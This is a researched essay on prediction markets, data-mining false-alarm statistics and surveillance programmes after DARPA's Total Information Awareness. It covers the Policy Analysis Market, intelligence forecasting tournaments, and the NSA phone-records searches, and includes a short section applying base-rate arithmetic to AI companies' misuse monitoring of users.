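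TIA had no legal authority to pass on. Congress wrote new limits for the tools it kept. Wyden had been trying since at least early 2004 to make the executive branch disclose its data-mining projects, and in 2007 Congress passed a law requiring agencies to report them every year. The reports continue; ODNI's *Data Mining Report* for 2021 to 2023 covers IARPA, the research agency that absorbed the Disruptive Technology Office. But the law defines data mining as a search for predictive patterns and excludes searches that begin with a particular person or group. The link-discovery tools that Sniffen's sources saw survive in 2004 could therefore be in daily use today without appearing in any of these reports.

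## Forecasting experiments and the later life of the policy market

After Congress cut off TIA's funding, a new sponsor supported parts of the program, but no agency is known to have taken over the Policy Analysis Market. The idea behind the market returned in 2010, when the intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network and IARPA, their research funder, began paying teams of researchers to find better ways of combining many people's forecasts. Both efforts produced respectable forecasts, but analysts almost never used them.

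### Pricing combinations of events

The price of a single contract can be read directly as a probability, but much of the knowledge PAM's designers wanted to collect was conditional. *The Policy Analysis Market*, a short account of the design by Polk, Hanson and colleagues from June 2003, gives the example of an expert on Jordan who can judge how a long war in Iraq would affect the monarchy but knows nothing special about the war itself. Even if each of PAM's hundred or so markets had been a simple yes-or-no question, the answers could have combined in about 10^30 ways. On an ordinary exchange, where every buyer needs a seller, almost none of those combinations would trade. The designers expected a thin market even with 10,000 traders.

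Their answer was an automated market maker, a program that quotes a price for every combination, accepts any trade at that price and then adjusts the price. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) based it on a scoring rule, a formula that rewards forecasters for accuracy. Each trader changes the current forecast and receives the difference between the new forecast's score and the old one's. In the logarithmic version, a trader who moves the probability of an outcome from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) if that outcome occurs, where b is a constant that sets the size of the stakes. If the trader lowered the probability of the outcome that occurs, the result is negative and the trader pays.

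The hypothetical prices from PAM's website, quoted earlier, can show how this works. They implied a 60 percent chance that Jordan's monarchy would fall if Iraq's regime survived a month of war. Suppose the Jordan expert thinks that chance is 75 percent, and that b is $100. She changes two of the four prices:

| Outcome | Price before | Price after | Expert's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraqi regime survives, monarchy falls | 30 cents | 37.5 cents | gains $22.31 |
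| Iraqi regime survives, monarchy survives | 20 cents | 12.5 cents | loses $47.00 |
| Iraqi regime falls, monarchy falls | 5 cents | 5 cents | nothing |
| Iraqi regime falls, monarchy survives | 45 cents | 45 cents | nothing |

If her 75 percent is right, she makes about $5 on average when the regime survives (0.75 × 22.31 − 0.25 × 47.00). Her bet leaves the market's estimate of the regime's survival at 50 percent, since she has no information about that. It raises the estimated overall chance of an overthrow from 35 to 42.5 percent, although nobody has traded a contract on the monarchy alone. Separate markets on Jordan and Iraq could not have reflected what she knew.

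The sponsor pays for this service because the market maker loses money to traders who improve the forecast. In the logarithmic version, the market maker can lose at most b × ln 2 on a yes-or-no question that starts at 50 percent, or $69 in this example. A hundred such questions cost the sponsor at most $6,931, whether traders bet on them separately or in every possible combination.

### What PAM's designers tested

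At the end of the project's first phase, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days in a combinatorial market adapted from Net Exchange's earlier products. They made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls "a serious failure".

The team then compared three designs in the experimental economics laboratories at Caltech, again with students. They tested a conventional market that allowed bets only on single events, a combinatorial call market, which gathers orders and matches them together, and Hanson's market maker. Both combinatorial designs did better than the conventional one, and the market maker was the most accurate. In these runs six traders set 255 independent prices in five minutes, about one for every seven seconds of a trader's time. The traders were pricing the 256 possible combinations of answers to eight yes-or-no questions, and because those prices must add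 up to a dollar, the first 255 determine the last.

These runs showed that a handful of people can produce a consistent set of prices for hundreds of combinations when the experimenter has given each of them a relevant clue. Experiments with students could not show whether people with real knowledge of Syria or Iran would take part, or whether the public held enough scattered knowledge to be worth collecting. The Pentagon cancelled the public trial that was supposed to answer those questions.

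### The classified market

PAM's team had also considered running markets inside government agencies. According to Hanson, it chose a public market instead because conditional transfers of money between agencies raised legal problems and no single agency was strongly interested. The Intelligence Community Prediction Market avoided the legal problem by using points instead of money, which also kept officials from having a financial stake in events they might influence.

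Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) give the history of the intelligence community's prediction market in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*. IARPA and an office under the Director of National Intelligence launched it in 2010. Over ten years about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, although a few hundred regulars did much of the trading. Its link to PAM is through ideas. David Mandel, a researcher at Canada's defense research agency, has pointed out that it closely resembled a proposal Looney made in response to PAM. None of these accounts describes PAM's money or software passing to it.

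Stastny and Lehner (2018) ran the most detailed public test of the market's accuracy under an IARPA contract, published as *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*. They took 41 well-regarded intelligence reports from 2012 to 2014, each the consensus of analysts from several agencies, and turned statements in them into 99 questions for the market. Because reports rarely contain numerical probabilities, they asked five experienced analysts who had not written the reports to estimate the probability each report implied. They then compared those estimates with the market's price on the same day.

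The average error, meaning the distance between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), was 0.302 for the market and 0.416 for the reports. Answering 50 percent to every question would give an error of 0.5. The market's advantage was largest on questions that the administrators posted soon after a report came out and almost vanished after fifty days, so fresher news alone does not explain it. When the readers updated a report's forecast with current events, its error fell only to 0.394.

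The reports were also hard to interpret. On 83 questions, at least two analysts estimated what a report implied, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

Neither method was well calibrated, meaning that events did not happen about as often as the stated probabilities implied:

| Stated probability | Market: number of questions | Market: share that happened | Reports: number of questions | Reports: share that happened |
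|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 33 | 3% | 19 | 21% |
| 20–40% | 35 | 11% | 29 | 3% |
| 40–60% | 10 | 30% | 22 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 15 | 27% | 24 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 6 | 100% | 5 | 60% |

Both traders and report writers overestimated how likely events were to happen. When the market's price was between 60 and 80 percent, the event occurred only about one time in four.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, raised a more basic objection, that the study had not really measured the reports. The five readers' own forecasts, made before reading, correlated strongly (0.52) with what they then said the reports implied, so a reader who forecast badly made the reports look bad. Mandel also scored the readers' own forecasts by average squared error (the Brier score, where lower is better). The market scored 0.188 and the readers scored 0.194 before reading the reports, a difference well within chance.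 After reading them, the readers improved to 0.150, slightly better than the market, but that gap was not statistically significant either.

The choice of measure affects this result. The readers' first guesses had an average absolute error of 0.371, higher than the market's 0.302. The forecasts showed little skill on either measure. About 18 of the 99 events happened, so someone who answered "no" to every question with complete confidence would have scored about 0.18 on both, easily beating the market on absolute error and roughly tying with it on squared error. But nobody could have known in advance that "no" would be right so often. The study is fair evidence that the market was no worse than good analysts, but weak evidence that it was better.

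The written analysis was useful even where its forecasts were poor. In 37 cases, a reader's forecast moved away from a report's conclusion after they read it, and in 32 of those cases the forecast improved. Stastny and Lehner suggest that agencies use crowds to estimate what will happen and reports to explain why.

### ACE and the Good Judgment Project

IARPA's forecasting tournament, Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), ran from 2010 to 2015. It relied mainly on prediction polls, in which people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won the tournament. According to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015), the project recruited roughly 3,000 amateurs through mailing lists, social media and its own website. In the second year it put the most accurate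 2 percent, whom it called "superforecasters", into teams.

Samotin and colleagues attribute the project's success to three practices. It trained people to recognize their biases and to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before). It let forecasters work in teams. Most importantly for the agencies, it developed an algorithm that identified the best forecasters and gave their answers more weight.

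*Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports a randomized experiment within the tournament that assigned more than 2,400 participants to prediction markets or prediction polls and compared their forecasts on 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll answers. The project's later lead over markets must therefore be due in good part to how it selected people and weighted their answers, and an agency that only averaged people's opinions should not expect to repeat it.

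The project's best-known result is also its least documented. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) cites an interview with Tetlock for the claim that the project outperformed the classified market by 25 to 30 percent. Washingtonian reported that Mellers had "heard" that superforecasters were about 30 percent more accurate than their counterparts in the agency, who had access to secrets. Both may refer to the same comparison, since the people trading on the classified market were cleared government employees and contractors. Neither account lists the questions or scores. Even if the figure is right, it compares a carefully weighted combination of selected forecasters' predictions with a market that officials used alongside their regular jobs, so it does not establish that amateurs can beat a specialist on the specialist's own subject.

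The setting also favored outsiders. Warren Hatch runs the company that grew out of the project. In Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, he acknowledges that the company's forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, for example when political decisions depend on classified data.

### Why analysts did not use the forecasts

One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that 10 to 20 finished intelligence estimates had cited the classified market in total. None of their interviewees knew of any attempt to include prediction poll output in a finished report. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, took responsibility for the market for a while and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a permanent system was not a research funder's job, and the money ran out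 in 2020. Like PAM in 2003, the classified market lacked a committed agency, though it caused no public controversy.

To find out why, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew the two programs. They sorted the answers under five explanations drawn from earlier research, and an answer could count toward more than one.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
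| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Lack of interest among decision-makers | 56% |
| Doubt or ignorance about the tools' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

One complaint under "bureaucratic politics" was that no office had the job of bringing new methods into analysis across the agencies. One interviewee thought middle managers feared a record of their mistakes, and another called the method disruptive because it gave a junior analyst's opinion the same weight as a senior analyst's. On lack of interest, a former analyst said of the market, "I saw it as people who were bored", and an official argued that major decisions rarely depend on whether the chance of something is 20 or 40 percent.

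The percentages are less reliable than they look. In the key question, the researchers asked how to get new forecasting initiatives past the research stage, then inferred reasons for past failure from the advice they received. An answer counted toward an explanation if any one of the three researchers thought it fit. Most interviewees also came from the researchers' own contacts in forecasting, so they probably liked these tools more than the average analyst did. Even so, the large gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two suggests that better software would not have saved the market. Many interviewees thought it would have survived if a senior official had asked to see the crowd's forecasts.

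Memories of the 2003 scandal are not among the main explanations for the neglect. Ciocca and colleagues, whose paper also drew on 25 interviews and had Horowitz as an author, concluded that the neglect had little to do with political sensitivity. They blamed the gap between research and routine use, which defense officials call "the valley of death". By 2008, DARPA itself had returned to forecasting political crises with the automated Integrated Conflict Early Warning System, which ran until 2018 and involved no betting.

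The agencies tried again in 2021, when the National Intelligence Council announced a new crowd forecasting platform, INFER. Ciocca and colleagues advised using polls rather than a market, and pointed to Cosmic Bazaar, a British government platform, as a success. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* later proposed that the Director of National Intelligence's office develop a next-generation program in which officials would help write the questions. Their involvement would address the complaint that forecasters answered measurable questions rather than important ones.

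Software may now replace much of the crowd. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which ran from 2016 to 2020, had already combined human forecasters with machine methods. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing test, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than the best language models in 2024. Their lead had narrowed by October 2025, and the institute extrapolated that models would catch up around November 2026. Models have improved so fast since then that the 2025 ranking is a poor guide to the present. Cheap, accurate machine forecasts would remove the cost of recruiting thousands of people, but they would not give policymakers a reason to ask for a probability.

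### Betting on war and death

The classified market avoided the moral argument that had ended PAM because it used points and stayed secret. Commercial exchanges have since revived that argument on a much larger scale. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known American companies, let the public bet real money on elections, wars and the fate of political leaders.

The oldest objection is that a bettor might cause the harm. The economist Kip Viscusi, quoted in Econlib's *Viscusi on Risk* (2007), worried that people who could win a lot of money on an attack might launch one. Econlib replied, as Looney had, that ordinary financial markets already offer that opportunity, and that the 9/11 Commission had found no evidence that terrorists used it. This reply is weaker when the stakes are larger or when one person could easily bring about the event.

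Econlib answered the worry that adversaries would trade to mislead officials by citing a growing body of research in which attempts at manipulation made prices more accurate. Informed traders can profit by correcting a false price, so manipulation attracts them. The argument depends on there being informed traders with enough money to correct the price. An election market has plenty of them, but a market on a secret plot might have none, in which case a foreign intelligence service could distort the price for as long as it was willing to pay.

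A third worry is that prices might warn the adversary. If the price of a contract on an attack at a particular port jumps, the plotters learn that someone suspects them and can switch targets. Two years after the cancellation, Hanson defended terrorism futures, which PAM had never planned to offer. He proposed hiding some prices from the public and reducing traders' anonymity. Peter (2005), a stock trader who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, summarized and criticized this defense in a post titled *Terrorism Futures*. He was sympathetic to the project but thought hiding prices would be harder than it sounds. Traders can often infer a hidden price from changes in their own account balances, so the exchange would have to hide the balances too, and many people would then not bother to trade.

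Hanson also addressed what Peter calls decision selection bias. Suppose traders price the chance of an attack on a port if the government adds guards. Officials tend to add guards when they have secret warnings, so traders will reasonably set that price high, and a naive reader would conclude that guards make attacks more likely. Correcting for this requires officials to make some decisions without using their private information, for instance at random. Peter thought Hanson's remedies would be politically difficult, and a government seems unlikely to assign guards at random.

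In 2026, Washington was alarmed by cases in which people on the government's own side may have traded on its secrets, a risk that received much less attention in 2003. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill as Democrats turn up heat*, a Polymarket trader made more than $400,000 by betting on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before American forces captured him in January. Oyer (2026), in *Insider bets on Venezuela and other military action*, reported in June that Congress and regulators were weighing tougher rules after alleged insider bets tied to military action and classified information.

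If the trader did have inside knowledge, the trades moved private information into a public price, as theorists of such markets intend, but they also leaked a military operation to anyone watching that price. PAM would have faced the same danger. Polk and colleagues planned for a trusted bank to hold all the funds and be the only party that knew who the traders were, because they thought the experts they most wanted would insist on anonymity.

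Contract wording has also caused trouble. Kalshi offered a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After he was killed, it refused to pay traders who had bet that he would, because its rules excluded death. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, has said the company does not list markets directly tied to death. But a contract that excludes one of the most likely ways for an elderly autocrat to lose power is a poor forecast of whether he will. PAM's main contracts would have avoided this problem by paying out on a country's overall instability, as judged by the Economist Intelligence Unit.

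On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act by voice vote. It was the first bill aimed at the industry to pass either chamber, and the House has yet to vote on it. The bill would bar exchanges supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal futures regulator, from offering contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, American military operations or a person's death. The ban would also cover contracts that depend mainly on a death without mentioning one. It would make many of PAM's planned contracts illegal on these exchanges, including those on military casualties and deaths from terrorism.

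The CFTC has chosen a more flexible approach. In June it proposed limits on war and terrorism bets (PYMNTS, *CFTC Looks to Curb War-Related Prediction Market Bets*, 2026), and on 4 December it approved a final rule. The rule gives the agency a 90-day process for reviewing contracts on terrorism, assassination, war, gaming and unlawful acts, and lets it block any it finds contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Another bill, aimed at insiders, would bar the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from these markets (Tupikova, *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*, 2026).

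Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called conflict markets a "complicated question" while defending them as a source of useful information. PAM's sponsors made the same defense, but they planned to give the information to officials and to cap bets at a few tens of dollars.

### What a forecast could say about a biological attack

The Pentagon's most notorious sample question was whether terrorists would attack Israel with bioweapons in the next year. If a market or a panel of superforecasters had put the chance at one in a thousand, nobody could have checked the answer. Suppose forecasters assigned that probability to 99 different attacks, as many questions as Stastny and Lehner had, and were exactly right. There would still be a 91 percent chance that none of the attacks took place. If the true risk of each were one in a million, there would almost certainly be none, so an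 absence of attacks could not show which probability was correct.

The usual rewards give forecasters little incentive to estimate small probabilities accurately. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who says "zero" when the true probability is one in a thousand loses, on average, one millionth of a point. The logarithmic market maker is more sensitive to rare events, but with b at $100, a trader who correctly raises the price from one in a million to one in a thousand risks 10 cents for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $691, and expects to gain 59 cents. In a book edited by Hahn and Tetlock, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz list accuracy on small probabilities among five open questions about prediction markets.

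Secrecy is an even greater obstacle. Crowds forecast well when many people each know part of the answer. A few conspirators growing a pathogen in private leave the public little information to pool, and Hatch says superforecasters add least in that situation. An acquaintance who notices something should call the police rather than bet on it first.

Hanson argued, however, that terrorism futures might be useful even without precise numbers if they could separate one-in-a-thousand risks from one-in-a-million risks, so that defenders would know which targets and methods to worry about. Peter replied that much counterterrorism money goes to politically favored projects regardless of risk, and that a few bits of information might not change that. Hanson thought markets would be more useful for estimating how changes in the homeland security budget would affect the harm done by terrorism.

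In biology, the more promising questions resolve often enough for forecasters to build a track record. IARPA's ForeST program, which ran from 2013 to 2015, asked crowds about developments in science and technology, partly to get early notice of new means of bioterrorism. Forecasters can also estimate how far an outbreak will spread once someone has detected it. Public health experts at a 2021 forecasting conference held by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House were fairly confident that they could predict disease outbreaks. Ciocca and colleagues report that the experts had difficulty communicating the predictions to policymakers.

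## Statistical theory of false alarms when plots are rare

Rarity causes as much trouble in searching for plotters as in forecasting attacks. USACM (2003), the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, raised the problem in a letter to Congress about TIA. Because the system would watch the entire population, it wrote, even a very small error rate would label many law-abiding Americans as possible terrorists. It added that real terrorists would take care to look statistically normal.

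The objection concerns precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

Precision, the share of flagged people who are plotters, is s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)), where p is the share of the population who are plotters, s is the share of plotters the system detects, and f is the share of innocent people it flags by mistake. When plotters are much rarer than false alarms, precision is roughly s·p/f. Better detection then helps little because s cannot exceed 1, so a large improvement requires cutting f.

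Suppose that 3,000 of 300 million people are plotters, and that a system detects 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It finds 2,970 plotters and flags about 3 million innocent people, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is about 0.1 percent. For half its alarms to be correct, the system would have to wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent people.

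Counting events instead of people makes the result worse. Schneier's *Data Mining for Terrorists* assumes a trillion emails, calls, purchases and other events a year in the United States, ten of them part of real plots. A 1 percent false-alarm rate would then produce a billion false alarms for each plot and give the police 27 million leads to check every day.

Some of the critics' figures were too high. The computing committee calculated that a 99.9 percent accurate system that checked everyone monthly could wrongly identify 3 million people a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, pointed out that this assumes each month's errors fall on different people. A system that mistook a chemistry teacher for a bomb maker in January would probably do so again in February, so the total could be up to ten times too high. Even then, the system would wrongly identify about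 300,000 people.

### The comparison with credit-card fraud

Advocates of data mining often cited banks, which score card transactions for fraud in real time. In its March 2003 paper on TIA, the Congressional Research Service compared a published fraud-detection trial with a hypothetical terrorism case. The last column of the table below applies the fraud detector's error rates to the terrorism case.

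| | Card-fraud trial | Terrorism case | Terrorism case with the fraud detector's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongdoers among them | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Wrongdoers found | 50,000 | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| False alarms | 80,000 | 298,500 | 199,000 |
| Cases to check per wrongdoer found | 2.6 | 200 | 81 |

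The Service's figure of 200 is a misleading measure of rarity because the Service assumed that the software would flag 30 percent of terrorists and 30 percent of everyone else, which is no better than drawing names at random. The last column shows the effect of rarity alone, which raises the workload from 2.6 cases to 81.

The trial also used a sample with a deliberately high rate of fraud, so a larger share of alarms would be false at a bank. Banks can tolerate this because a phone call to the cardholder usually resolves an alarm. Investigating a suspected terrorist takes much longer and may harm the person.

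### Too few plots to learn from

Banks also have thousands of confirmed frauds a year from which their software can learn. In *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006), Jeff Jonas, a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank that published the paper, argued that terrorism offers nothing comparable. They saw no pattern of preparation for software to learn, because there are only one or two major attacks every few years and each is planned differently. They thought investigators should start from known suspects, which was possible before September 11, when several hijackers shared addresses, phone numbers and credit cards.

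One alternative is to flag whatever looks unusual. The National Research Council's *Data Mining and Information Fusion* (2008), an appendix to its report on privacy and terrorism, explains why this mostly catches innocent people. The more characteristics a search checks, the more likely any given person is to look odd. For example, if 20 unrelated habits each mark 5 percent of people as unusual, 64 percent of the population will be unusual in at least one way.

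Jonas and Harper's example from practice was Seisint, the company behind MATRIX. After the attacks, its owner, Hank Asher, eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper correctly stressed that over 99 percent of the names were wrong, even though Asher already knew who had carried out the attack and how. Hijackers were still some 60,000 times as common on the list as in the population, so the scoring did concentrate the search. The more serious weakness is that Asher chose his criteria, which included ethnicity and religion, after the attacks, so his list is no evidence of how the method would do against a plot by different people.

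A National Security Agency project called Skynet had the same shortage of examples. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, researchers had data on seven known terrorists and a random sample of 100,000 mobile phone users. They trained the software on six of the terrorists and tested whether it could find the seventh. Even a perfect score on all seven would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 65 percent. Zero false alarms among 100,000 people would be compatible with a false alarm rate of 3 in 100,000, or 9,000 false alarms in a population of 300 million.

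Kim Taipale, who ran a research center on technology and security policy, replied to Jonas and Harper in testimony before the Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). Taipale argued that attacks are rare but the activities that go into them are not. Software could learn to recognize identity theft, money transfers, front businesses and weapons purchases separately, and analysts could look for people who combined them. Red teams could draw on the training manuals that jihadist websites publish. Terrorists who changed their habits to avoid detection would run extra risks, as IRA members did when they turned off a main road to avoid a British roadblock and met soldiers watching the side roads.

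This answers the claim that there is nothing to learn from, but it does not remove the false alarms, because most people who send money abroad or set up small companies have lawful reasons. The National Research Council's committee warned that software trained on invented plots would copy what analysts already suspect and miss new kinds of attack. Investigators could check a sample of the people the software flagged, but it would be hard to tell how many plotters it had missed, because those plotters would be hidden among everyone else.

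### Staged searches of linked records

The simplest form of the objection assumes a single test that sorts everybody into terrorists and non-terrorists. Jensen and colleagues, whose research DARPA funded, called this a naive model. A realistic system would rank people by suspicion, look more closely at those near the top, and use the connections between them.

The arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose everyone flagged in the first illustration goes through a second check, which detects 90 percent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent people. That check would leave 2,673 plotters and about 30,000 innocent people flagged, raising precision from 0.1 percent to about 8 percent.

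That result requires the two checks to be independent, meaning that innocent people who failed the first are no more likely than anyone else to fail the second. In practice they often are. An importer of farm chemicals might fail a check on purchases and then a check on foreign bank transfers, because the same business explains both. Precision falls quickly as such overlaps become more common:

| Share of wrongly flagged people whom the second check flags again | Innocent people still flagged | Precision |
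|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent checks) | 30,000 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 300,000 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 1.5 million | 0.2% |
| 100% | 3 million | 0.09% |

In the last row the second check does harm, since it clears nobody and loses 297 real plotters.

Jensen and colleagues simulated a second pass that used personal connections. They created 1,000 groups of five people and made everyone in about 2 percent of the groups a plotter. They drew each person's suspicion score from a bell curve whose average was 1.5 standard deviations higher for plotters. Each person had four links to other people, about half of them in the same group. The second pass averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them. An innocent person with an unlucky score usually had innocent contacts, who pulled the average down, while plotters raised one another's averages. The second pass was more accurate than the first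 at every threshold.

By a rough calculation from these settings, a threshold that catches half the plotters flags about 7 percent of innocent people on the first pass and about 2 percent on the second. In a country of 300 million, that would cut false alarms from about 20 million to about 6 million. A stricter threshold would flag fewer people but miss more plotters.

The simulation also suggested a way to collect less data. Gathering links only for the 2 percent of people with the highest scores and for their contacts reduced accuracy somewhat, but the system then needed complete records on only about a tenth of the population.

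They acknowledged that the method gives almost no help against a plotter who works alone. It also assumes that first-pass errors are unrelated to people's connections, which is "almost certainly false for many specific cases." Relatives and colleagues are alike in many innocent ways, so software that wrongly suspects one may suspect them all, and averaging would then reinforce the mistake. Plotters could also stop contacting each other or create misleading links. Jensen conceded to Sniffen that "high numbers of false positives can result."

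The most optimistic calculation came from Ted Senator, who had managed DARPA's link-discovery research under Poindexter. His *On the Efficacy of Data Mining for Security Applications* proposed starting with a high-risk 5 percent of the population in which plotters are ten times as common. If that means ten times the national average, the group contains 15 million people and 1,500 of the 3,000 plotters. Two independent checks, 99 and 99.9 percent accurate, would flag about 1,480 plotters and 150 innocent people, so about 90 percent of those flagged would be plotters. Investigators would then follow links from the plotters they had found to the 1,500 outside the group.

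This too depends on the checks' errors being independent. If the second check again flagged one in ten of the people wrongly flagged by the first, 15,000 innocent people would remain and precision would drop to 9 percent. Staged systems also reduce privacy, since they gain accuracy by collecting more data on the people who reach the later stages, as Senator acknowledged in *Multi-Stage Classification* (2005).

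Senator mainly suggested drawing the high-risk group from existing police and intelligence files, where people appear because somebody already had a reason to record them. Senator conceded, for the reasons Jonas and Harper gave, that pattern-based search was unlikely to be useful as the first step in screening a whole population. The two sides therefore disagreed less than their language implied. Both wanted to use prior suspicion to narrow the search, but they differed over how much patterns could add after that.

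### The same arithmetic for an AI service

The formula also applies to misuse monitoring, in which an AI company looks for dangerous activity among users of its models. Suppose a service has one billion users, 100 of whom seriously intend to cause a catastrophe. Monitoring that detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else produces 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Precision is 0.09 percent, almost the same as in the first TIA illustration, because the false-alarm rate is a hundred times lower but plotters are also a hundred times rarer.

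The workload is much smaller, however. At 15 minutes each, 100,000 cases would take 25,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time reviewers for a year. A false alarm can also do less harm than a police inquiry if the company only declines to answer a question. But if the company treats every flagged message as a separate case and each user sends 1,000 messages a year, the same error rate produces an unmanageable 100 million false alarms.

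An AI company has some direct information about users' purposes, which TIA's software would have had to infer from air tickets and purchases. A user who asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily, for example, has stated part of the purpose. Some requests also have very few legitimate uses. If only 1,000 innocent users a year asked for a particular laboratory procedure, and 90 of the 100 plotters asked for it too, precision would be 8 percent after a single check. The shortage of past cases also matters less here, because experts can write thousands of examples of dangerous requests. But software trained on those examples learns to recognize dangerous content, and a vaccine researcher may ask for the same content as a poisoner.

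A longer conversation helps a monitor identify real threats when later messages add something new, such as an interest in avoiding detection. It helps much less when one innocent fact explains every message. For example, a doctoral student's tenth question about a virus is hardly more suspicious than the first. Having a second model reread the conversation has a similar weakness, because it sees the same words and may make the same mistake. Confirming that the user works at a virology laboratory is closer to an independent check.

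Other difficulties would remain however good the software became. A plotter can lie about why they are asking, or split the work into questions that thousands of students also ask and spread them over several accounts or services. Someone working alone has no suspicious contacts for a method like Jensen's to use. The company would also struggle to measure its detection rate. In the illustration, monitoring misses ten plotters among almost a billion users it did not flag, so auditors would have to check about 100 million randomly chosen accounts to expect to find one.

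## Evaluations of deployed systems for phone records and disease surveillance

From 2001 to 2019, the NSA searched Americans' telephone records for links to terrorists. Over the same years, health and security agencies built systems to detect biological attacks early. Unlike the TIA prototype, both efforts ran long enough for reviewers to evaluate what they had achieved. Several reviewers of the phone searches had security clearances, so they could check claims of secret successes as well as public ones.

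### How the NSA searched phone records

Until May 2006, the NSA collected the records on the president's authority alone. That month, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved the collection under section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The fullest public description of the program is in the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent bipartisan agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. The board's members received classified briefings and a demonstration at the NSA.

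Every day, certain telephone companies sent the NSA records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records showed the phone numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what was said, and the NSA kept them for five years. An analyst had to start a search with a particular number, the "seed", and one of 22 designated officials first had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist organization. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with those in turn (the third hop). The NSA calls this contact chaining. In the terms of the TIA debate it is subject-based search, and the agency stated that it ran no pattern-based searches on these records.

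People who could not be used as seeds under the rule could still turn up in the results. If each number has 75 new contacts, the second hop reaches 5,625 numbers and the third more than 420,000. The NSA could keep these results beyond five years, search them again using numbers that no official had approved, and combine them with other data. PCLOB estimated that the store of past results held 120 million numbers (emptywheel, *PCLOB Estimates 120 Million Phone Numbers in Corporate Store*, 2014). About 285 searches would produce that many if their results never overlapped. Real results do overlap, because many people call the same relatives and businesses, so the store probably held fewer. Even so, searches that began with a few hundred suspects could take in a large part of the country.

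The NSA had several reasons for wanting everyone's records in advance. An analyst could follow a chain of calls almost at once, while a subpoena or similar demand to each company might take days. The archive also went back five years, while companies had to keep records for only eighteen months. Most importantly, it could show indirect links. Suppose suspect A calls B, whom nobody has reason to investigate, and B also calls C, another suspect. An investigator with only A's records would see an unremarkable call to B and might never ask for B's records. Or suppose A calls D, E and F, and E and F always call each other soon after one of them hears from A. The archive would show that E and F deserved more attention than D.

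### What the inspectors general found

In 2008 Congress ordered a review of the whole presidential program, code-named Stellarwind, which had included wiretaps as well as records. The inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified summary in July 2009. Most of the intelligence officials they interviewed had difficulty naming specific cases in which the program had directly contributed to a success. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded that it had some value but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. The CIA's inspector general could not reach a conclusion, because the CIA had never set up a way to track what became of the information.

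The FBI did have some figures, which became public in 2015. According to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* (2015), FBI lawyers sampled the tips the bureau received from the program between 2001 and 2004. They counted a tip as significant if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or develop a confidential informant. By that generous standard, 1.2 percent of the tips were significant. The lawyers then reviewed every lead the wiretaps produced from August 2004 to January 2006 and found none useful.

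About one tip in 83 was significant, a better rate than a search of the whole population would produce. In the earlier illustration, only about one alarm in a thousand was correct, even with a detector that was 99 percent accurate. The NSA started from suspects, which should raise precision, but agents still received about 82 fruitless tips for each useful one.

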